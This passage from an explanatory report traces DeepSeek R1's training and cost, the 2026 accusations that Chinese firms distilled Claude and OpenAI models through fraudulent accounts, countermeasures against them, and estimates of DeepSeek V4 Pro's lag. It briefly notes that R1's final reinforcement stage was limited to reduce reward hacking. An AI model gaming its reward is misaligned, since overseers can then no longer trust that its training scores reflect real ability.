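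### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a chain of thought. To make a usable product, DeepSeek went back to the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3 and trained it in four stages.

1. It fine-tuned the model on thousands of readable examples. Most began as correct answers from R1-Zero, which people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote in a more conversational style.
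2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, keeping only correct answers, and added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. It then fine-tuned the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3 on all of them.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. Neural networks judged these qualities, so DeepSeek used their rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps to limit reward hacking.

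The table follows the model through these stages. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses another language model to judge answers to general requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The finished R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME and four points lower on graduate-level science questions. The extra stages mainly made the model more pleasant to use. Nearly all of its mathematical ability came from the simple loop of questions, attempts and automatic checks, so the method was easy for others to try.

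### Compute and cost

DeepSeek did not at first publish what the reinforcement learning cost. In January 2025 Erdil estimated it at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or $1 million. He multiplied the number of training steps by the answers per step, the tokens per answer, the active parameters and the operations per parameter:

8,000 × 65,536 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

Erdil took the number of answers per step from DeepSeek's earlier work and warned that it was his largest source of uncertainty. DeepSeek later disclosed that the number was 512. With that figure and the actual 10,400 steps, the same formula gives about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or twice as much if the average answer was 8,000 tokens long. Either way, the total is less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3.

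The published cost, which again assumes $2 per chip hour, was also lower than Erdil's estimate.

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Training R1-Zero took almost 4% as many chip hours as pre-training DeepSeek-V3, but a much smaller percentage of the compute. This is probably because writing long answers one token at a time leaves much of a chip's capacity unused.

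The $294,000 does not include the cost of DeepSeek-V3, which would bring the total to about $5.9 million. It also leaves out salaries and earlier experiments, such as trials on a model with 30 billion parameters. The two main runs together took less than 12 days on 512 chips, so DeepSeek must have spent most of the 130 days on other work, such as finishing the base model, preparing questions and finding settings that worked.

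Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute o1 took. Epoch AI assumes that o1's reasoning training used between 1% and 30% as much compute as its base model, presumably GPT-4o. Epoch AI puts the base model's compute at 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the reasoning training would have used between 10²³ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its *How far can reasoning models scale* treats the old estimate for R1 as a possible guide to o1, because the models had similar scores. These figures therefore can't establish how much more efficient DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was. The base models are easier to compare. Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4o is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 11 times DeepSeek-V3's compute.

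### How complete the match was

On the 2024 AIME, R1 scored 79.8% and the December version of o1 scored 79.2%. The models were also close in competitive programming. DeepSeek reported both models' scores on 11 measures, and o1 scored higher on six, although two of those six are based on the same programming contests. The largest difference was on a test of factual knowledge, where o1 answered 47% of the questions correctly and R1 answered 30%.

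DeepSeek chose these benchmarks, and R1 might have seen versions of older questions in training. The 2025 AIME is a better test because it took place after R1's training. R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%, a difference of less than one problem out of 15, so R1's mathematical ability was evidently real.

R1 did worse on less familiar kinds of tasks. The table compares it with o1-preview, the weaker model from September, using scores from Epoch AI's *o1-preview* and *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)*. The last column shows R1-0528, an update DeepSeek released on May 28, 2025.

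| Test | o1-preview | R1 | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 134 | 139 | 141 |
| Practice AIME problems | 31% | 53% | 66% |
| Time horizon | 20 minutes | 27 minutes | 31 minutes |
| SimpleBench (conceptual reasoning) | 42% | 31% | 41% |
| WeirdML | 48% | 36% | 42% |

R1 was well ahead of o1-preview in mathematics but 11 points behind on SimpleBench and 12 behind on WeirdML. WeirdML asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems, where they have to understand the data instead of applying a standard method. R1-0528, released more than eight months after o1-preview, nearly closed the SimpleBench gap and halved the WeirdML gap.

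In August 2025, 11 months after o1-preview's release, open-weight models had not matched it on WeirdML. Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 roughly matched DeepSeek but had not passed it. Open-weight models therefore lagged o1 by about four months on AIME and more than 11 months on WeirdML.

R1's training probably explains part of the difference, since most of the training questions came from subjects with short, checkable answers. Guo and colleagues write that they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing each attempt took too long. But WeirdML has only 19 tasks, so it can't show how far behind R1 was on unfamiliar work in general.

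OpenAI had also announced o1's successor, o3, in December 2024, before R1 appeared. Epoch AI thinks o3 used ten times as much reasoning compute as o1. In *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that R1 came out at the best possible time for DeepSeek, just before a series of other releases. He writes that within two weeks it was clear that American companies were still ahead.

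### The fall in Nvidia's shares

On January 27, 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company in American history. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) links that month's plunge in American stocks to R1.

Investors had valued Nvidia on the assumption that better AI would require ever more of its chips. Many also expected companies without large numbers of the best chips to fall behind. But DeepSeek had apparently matched OpenAI with a small cluster of H800s, less capable chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

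DeepSeek had already published the low training cost of DeepSeek-V3, $5.6 million, in December, and it didn't publish R1's own cost until September 2025. The new development in January was a free model that showed its reasoning and scored about as well as o1. DeepSeek also charged $2.20 per million tokens of output, compared with OpenAI's $60.

R1's low cost didn't mean that AI companies would need fewer chips. R1 was cheap partly because reasoning training was new and small amounts of compute still brought large gains. Dario Amodei wrote that month that companies were quickly increasing their spending on it to "hundreds of millions and billions." Reasoning models also take more computation to run. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 generated an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem, while GPT-4o's whole answers averaged 711 tokens.

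R1 was a clearer threat to OpenAI's profit margins. Erdil thought most of the price difference came from OpenAI's large markup, since DeepSeek was selling access at close to cost. A customer satisfied with R1's answers had little reason to pay 27 times as much for o1.

### How R1's recipe spread

Because DeepSeek published its method and allowed others to train on R1's outputs, American companies could learn from it too. Nvidia modified Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained it on reasoning examples from R1, and then ran its own reinforcement learning for 140,000 chip hours. The result, Llama-Nemotron Ultra, scored about as well as R1 and o1. The AI researcher Huan Sun told Scientific American that R1 had been "quite influential" and might have influenced almost all research on reinforcement learning for language models up to that point in 2025.

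The leading companies rarely publish their training methods, so outsiders can't tell whether they adopted GRPO. But according to Mowshowitz, R1's popularity forced rivals to show users more of their models' chains of thought and to bring forward releases.

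## Claude and the distillation campaigns reported in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused several Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. DeepSeek's R1 had shown how much a follower can gain from knowing that an idea works. Distillation copies some of a model's skill directly, but it requires access to that model. If distillation explains much of the short lag, the leaders could lengthen it by cutting off that access.

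### How a student model learns from a teacher

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described the original form of distillation in 2015. A "teacher" model and a "student" model read the same text, and the teacher gives a probability to every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing this quantity:

loss = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is," the teacher assigns 90% to Canberra, 8% to Sydney and 2% to Melbourne. The student learns from all three probabilities at once, including that Sydney is a more likely wrong answer than Melbourne.

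A rival that buys answers normally sees only the word the teacher produced, so it trains on −ln q(Canberra) alone. Averaged over many answers, the two methods push the student in the same direction, but the rival gets a noisier signal. "Melbourne" would appear in only about one in 50 answers. Long answers partly make up for this, because a worked solution includes every intermediate step.

Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, prefers to describe distillation as training on synthetic data, and he thinks it may be the most useful everyday method for improving a model. The stronger model can supply final answers, write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, grade the student model's attempts or clean up existing data. Leading companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the dispute is over distilling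 a competitor's model.

### Anthropic's February account

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the three companies had evaded its access rules with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Share of total | What it sought |
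|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers for reinforcement learning, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 21% | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 79% | Coding by agents, use and coordination of tools |

Anthropic attributed the campaigns with "high confidence." It said account data matched particular DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff, the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its public product plans, and other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records.

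MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic noticed it. Anthropic then released a new Claude model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half of its requests to the new model. A follower can therefore start collecting a new model's answers almost immediately, although it still has to train on them. Working out the leader's methods may take months.

### Accusations from OpenAI and the US government

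Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek, in a memo to the House committee on competition with China, of trying to "free-ride" on American capabilities, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees getting around its restrictions, and that these employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that Microsoft researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service as early as 2024.

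The White House took up the issue in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, blamed actors based mostly in China but named no companies. On July 22, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he wrote on X that Moonshot had trained K3 on Anthropic's Fable, according to Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026).

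In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) repeated the charge and extended it to Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement," and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it improved their models. Some details also conflict. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1, so its data could have improved only later updates.

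Anthropic published much larger numbers that month in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The counts cover different periods, so the last column converts them to daily averages.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
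| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also accused MiniMax again and said that SenseTime, another Chinese company, had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

Counts like these can change a lot as a company investigates. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba was responsible for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The September figure covers an overlapping period of similar length and is five times higher. Either Alibaba's campaign grew very quickly in July or Anthropic had missed most of it.

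The September account gives only limited support to the White House's claim about K3. Anthropic attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot but says the campaigns targeted its Opus models. It says only one distillation case involved Fable, and it discusses Fable in the Z.ai case. The government may have other evidence. But Anthropic was still adjusting the safeguards on the newly launched Fable 5 in June, and Moonshot released K3 in mid-July, so Fable's answers could probably have influenced only the last stages of K3's training.

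Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved the exchanges for training. If that is true, some of the exchanges in the table were ordinary customer work. The practice could distort measurements of the lag, because a test run through either company's own service might partly measure Claude. Testing downloaded weights would avoid this problem.

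### The replies

The News International reported that DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when the newspaper published Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who said distillation was a standard industry technique and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder."

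China's Ministry of Commerce responded about a week after Kratsios accused Moonshot. It rejected the charge and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation from Georgetown University's CSET. According to DW, the ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States imposed sanctions. After the September advisory, it called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound."

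The ministry is right that American companies train on the outputs of Chinese models. Nvidia did so with R1, although DeepSeek had given everyone permission. Anthropic's complaint is about fraud and broken terms of service, and the popularity of distillation doesn't excuse either. Anthropic got little sympathy, however. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalls that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

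### How much skill distillation transfers

The best public evidence comes from models whose developers distilled them openly. DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 4 billion tokens of examples from R1, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI compares the results.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
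| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

MATH, like AIME, tests mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. Ho describes the training as distillation in the strict sense, using R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on written examples. The result is therefore a closer guide to what a rival could do with purchased answers.

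The largest student kept at least 87% of R1's score on every test. The smallest kept 86% on MATH but only 47% on GPQA, where guessing among four choices would score 25%. Ho estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. He finds such a large difference suspicious because it suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the test.

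Ho therefore looked for cases where a model kept about 95% of its performance across a broad range of tasks. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so Ho treats the sixfold reduction as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time.

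Ho's guess of a several-fold compute saving rests largely on these two examples. The guess is rough because one example shows a saving in data and the other a saving in parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute.

The accused companies seem to have had enough data for distillation. Ho attributes at least 10 million exchanges to MiniMax and assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 100 billion tokens, or 25 times what DeepSeek used on the Qwen models. Lambert estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot combined, and thinks that much data could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training.

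### What a follower still has to do itself

All the Qwen students began as capable models that Alibaba had pre-trained at its own expense. The 4 billion tokens taught them to reason with knowledge they had already learned from trillions of tokens in pre-training. A small student can also hold less of that knowledge. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same breadth of abilities.

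Distilled models may look better on benchmarks than they are in general use, because the developer chooses which questions to give the teacher model. OpenAI's mini models, for instance, often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual recall.

Reinforcement learning is harder to copy from another model. The attempts that GRPO compares have to come from the model being trained, because the training is meant to correct that model's own mistakes and reinforce methods it can already carry out. A teacher's solution shows what a good answer looks like but not where the student would have gone wrong. Lambert points out that generating attempts takes most of the computing in reinforcement learning, and a follower can't buy that part from a competitor, though it can buy tasks and grades.

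Adding a teacher model's answers to the training data can make the student model worse, and researchers often can't predict when it will. Lambert suspects Chinese companies have become very good at solving this problem because they have few chips. A company that pays for Claude's answers is in effect renting Anthropic's chips by the token, which is much easier than buying a large cluster.

A distilled model can also outperform the model it learned from. Claude Sonnet was at one time better than the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert attributes this largely to Anthropic's distilling Opus into it. A close match between two models is therefore compatible with heavy distillation. This weakens the argument by the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan, in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026), that Kimi K3 came too close to the best American models for distillation alone to explain it. Chan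 also points out that Chinese companies can now train models with trillions of parameters. This point is stronger, because they couldn't get the engineering for that from Claude's answers, however many they collected.

### Can 150,000 exchanges explain DeepSeek's models?

Lambert expected the 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February account to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next major model, V4, because there were so few of them. At his assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. For comparison, Olmo 3's developers used 20 billion tokens for fine-tuning alone, and DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion.

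How much a model learns depends on what the tokens contain as well as how many there are. DeepSeek transferred much of R1's reasoning to the Qwen models with 4 billion tokens, only slightly more than the top of that range, but it generated those tokens for a single purpose and kept only correct reasoning examples. By contrast, it divided its requests to Claude among reasoning, grading and politically sensitive questions, and a model can learn far less from a grade than from a full solution. Lambert's guess that a small team was experimenting fits these details well.

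He is probably right about those 150,000 exchanges, but they cover only the use of Claude that Anthropic had found by February. OpenAI was making its own complaint about DeepSeek. Ho mentions an analysis of telltale words and phrases that suggests DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Google's, though he isn't sure how much weight it deserves. By July 2026, if Anthropic's attribution is correct, DeepSeek was having more exchanges with Claude every five hours than Anthropic had counted in total by February.

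The later numbers can't explain earlier models. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told Congress in April that DeepSeek had used distillation to create R1. He cites DeepSeek's paper, which describes the use of external data. Outputs from American models may well have improved the base model. But R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics came from automatic checks of its own attempts, and DeepSeek would have had the same hints from OpenAI's announcement even if it had bought no answers.

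### What distillation may be worth in months

Ho's guess allows a rough conversion into time. Take "several-fold" to mean threefold, and use his estimate that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold a year. A follower with a fixed amount of compute would then reach a given level earlier by

ln(3) / ln(10) ≈ 0.48 years

or nearly six months. If the required compute falls only sixfold a year, the gain is about seven months. The average open-weight lag in early 2026 was four to six months, so on these assumptions it would have been roughly twice as long without distillation.

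That is probably too high, because a follower that lost access to Claude could still distill from an open-weight model. Lambert says there are already plenty of sources to distill from for mathematics, and he expected Claude's advantage as a teacher of agents to shrink within months. He doesn't consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' later-stage training, and he doubts its effect on the lag will be easy to measure.

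Kimi K3's uneven abilities provide a possible test of distillation's effect. American and British government evaluators tried it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting real browser flaws. K3 averaged 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% with their safeguards off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation explains why K3 did so much better on general tests. Anthropic blocks advanced cyberattack requests, so a dataset of Claude's outputs would contain few answers to them.

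The explanation is plausible but has two problems. Chinese models have trailed in cyber skills since at least early 2025, and the UK institute's estimate of a four- to seven-month lag for open models in cyber is close to the general average. K3's result fits that pattern without any special cause. Anthropic also reports that in its own experiments, a distilled model gained dangerous cyber and biological abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. It published no scores and has an interest in showing that distillation is dangerous. If Anthropic is right, filtering out one subject wouldn't leave such a clear gap.

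### Countermeasures by the companies

By the time of its February disclosure, Anthropic had tightened its identity checks, built automatic detectors for suspicious usage patterns and begun sharing information with other companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also begun to cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that users couldn't see. Goargula AI News (2026) reported that these degraded answers when the system detected possible distillation, which worried researchers because it could distort legitimate tests of the model. Anthropic apologized on June 11, and Willison (2026) quotes its admission that this was "the wrong tradeoff." The company promised to switch visibly to an older model instead. Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended a similar approach to the one Anthropic had apologized for, advising companies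 to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

Anthropic now also has Claude summarize its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. With Fable 5.1, it restricted changes to earlier parts of a conversation, a technique distillers had used to uncover hidden reasoning. Anthropic warns that legitimate developers' software that still makes such changes may lose parts of the model's reasoning and use significantly more output tokens until they update it.

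In October, Anthropic said that in early results the safeguards had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data and cut the reasoning tokens they extracted by a factor of 10 to 100, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The safeguards wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests.

Even a 99% cut might not be enough for the largest campaign, Alibaba's. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, its 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 trillion tokens. The cut would leave 15 billion, nearly four times what DeepSeek used to distill R1. The same cut would leave Z.ai with only about 0.3 billion. The effect of a cut also depends on whether the remaining answers include useful reasoning.

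Distillers can also switch to models with weaker protections. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to distill Fable's cyber skills before releasing GLM-5.3 but gave up when the safeguards degraded its results. Its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged those models' protections to be weaker. One company's defenses may therefore do little to slow fast followers unless its competitors have similar ones.

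### Countermeasures by the US government

Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that existing US export controls don't cover unauthorized distillation. In the April memo, the administration promised to help companies detect it and to look for ways to punish those responsible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill on the subject that month, according to Even Keel News (2026).

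The administration has tried not to attack open models. Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) that Kratsios praised legitimate distillation and open-weight development in the same week that he accused Moonshot. The distinction makes sense in principle but is hard to enforce, since a single request for data analysis looks the same whether a customer or a competitor sends it.

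Just Security proposes raising the pressure in stages. The government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. It would then bar American cloud providers from renting them computing power for training and sanction the people involved. If the companies carried on, it would impose full financial sanctions.

By itself, the first stage would probably do little to stop distillation. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, and Anthropic says it caught the company distilling Claude in June 2026. Listing could still reduce a company's supply of chips, which Lambert thinks would matter far more than trying to block access to models. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), the cybersecurity writer Tom Uren also doubts that the United States can stop distillation.

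So far the countermeasures have had no visible effect on the lag. By Sebastian Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. But Moonshot could have collected much of its training data for K3.1 Pro before Anthropic introduced its strongest defenses in September, so models that begin training after then will be a better test.

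## DeepSeek V4 Pro: one model, estimates from two to eight months

DeepSeek released the open-weight model V4 Pro in late April 2026, 15 months after R1. Several organizations estimated that it trailed the best American models by anywhere from about two to about eight months. They all tested the same model, so nearly all of the spread comes from differences in their methods.

The longest estimate is from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. It also concluded that DeepSeek's published scores alone would put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months, writing in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the model reasoned better than GPT-5.2 but slightly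 worse than GPT-5.4.

In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) gives another short estimate, 2.2 months. The first closed model to reach V4 Pro's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index was Claude Sonnet 4.6, released that long before V4 Pro.

For cyber skills alone, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a five-month lag. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each.

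| Estimate by | Tests | American model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, from DeepSeek's data | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek | Standard reasoning benchmarks | Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI | 70 narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
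| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

Epoch's averages, four to six months for open-weight models and seven for Chinese ones, fall inside this range.

### How DeepSeek built it

V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them on each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, that took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3 but less than half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

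The biggest design change reduces the computation and memory needed to process long texts, which matters for agents that work on one task for hours. DeepSeek-V3 compressed what it stored about each token. V4 Pro also merges the entries for neighboring tokens. Some layers merge small groups and use only the most relevant merged entries, while others merge much larger groups and use all the merged entries. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro uses 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the memory that its predecessor V3.2 needed.

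DeepSeek also changed the later stages of training. It trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics, coding and agent work, using worked examples followed by GRPO. It then combined them into one model by distillation. The student model writes its own answers, and training reduces this quantity at each token:

loss = Σ q(w) × ln(q(w) / p(w))

As before, q(w) is the student's probability for token w and p(w) is the teacher's. The sum is weighted by the student's probabilities, so it mainly penalizes tokens that the student is likely to write and the teacher is not. The student trains on its own answers, so it also learns to recover from its mistakes. The method requires the teacher's full probabilities, which DeepSeek has because the teachers are its own specialist models.

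Some of V4 Pro's lag may have been bad luck. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) cites reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025 and lost time moving its software from Nvidia to Huawei chips, though it still trained V4 on Nvidia chips. A lag measured on one company's model includes delays like these, so it can overstate how far behind the company's methods are.

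### CAISI's formula

CAISI uses a simpler version of the method behind the ECI. It estimates the chance p that a model solves a single task:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. The model's chance of solving the task is 73% if θ is one unit higher than δ and 27% if it is one unit lower. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

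CAISI uses a one-parameter model, which leaves out the ECI's slopes. CAISI therefore assumes that every task separates strong AI models from weak ones equally well. That is unlikely to be exactly true, but CAISI says the simple version predicts results well.

The overall score weights five domains equally, and each domain weights its benchmarks equally. ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, is the only abstract reasoning benchmark, so it counts as much as all the mathematics benchmarks combined.

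CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine of the benchmarks. The table shows six of them, along with the overall score.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (held out) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
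| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Overall score | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 Pro's hacking score is an estimate, because CAISI ran only a sample of those tasks.

### What 460 points mean

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April 2026, scored 460 points more than V4 Pro. To see what that means, it helps to turn the formula into odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

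p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, and the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂) whatever the difficulty. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten. For GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro, the ratio is

10^(460/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

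How large a 14-fold difference looks depends on how hard the task is.

| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 51 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

The benchmark averages suggest a smaller ratio. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scores 78% and V4 Pro scores 44%, so their odds of success differ by a factor of only 4.5. The ratio is probably smaller because benchmarks include tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can, which pull the averages together.

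The margins of error are far too small to explain why CAISI's estimate differs from the shorter ones. If GPT-5 would score about 800 on this scale, the American frontier gained 460 points in around eight months, or 58 a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points would shift the lag by about two weeks. V4 Pro scored 199 points below Claude Opus 4.6.

### Three tests account for the difference

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 look level. *DeepSeek-V4* gives scores for both on 21 measures. V4 Pro is ahead on eight and behind on 13, but on eight of those 13 it trails by less than two percentage points.

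The models are also close on six of CAISI's nine benchmarks, where V4 Pro is ahead on four and never trails by more than five points. On the other three it trails by 14 points (CTF-Archive-Diamond), 16 (PortBench) and 17 (ARC-AGI-2). None of those three appears in DeepSeek's report. Without them, CAISI's results would suggest, as DeepSeek's data do, that V4 Pro had caught up with a model about two months old.

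Even the tie with GPT-5 is an average of quite different results. When CAISI tested GPT-5 in 2025, it scored 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, 87% on GPQA and 92% on each of two mathematics tests, according to CAISI's later report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. V4 Pro beat all four scores by three to 11 points. CAISI may have changed its setup, but if the scores are comparable, V4 Pro must have done worse than GPT-5 on other tests to tie with it overall.

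Saturation explains some of this. A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer show which is better. OTIS-AIME has 30 problems, and V4 Pro's 97% is one problem short of GPT-5.5's perfect score. CAISI's other two mathematics tests have fewer than 60 problems each, and all the models in its comparison scored at least 92% on them. Judged only by such tests, V4 Pro would hardly lag a model that has 14 times its odds of solving a task by CAISI's overall score.

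### Public and held-out benchmarks

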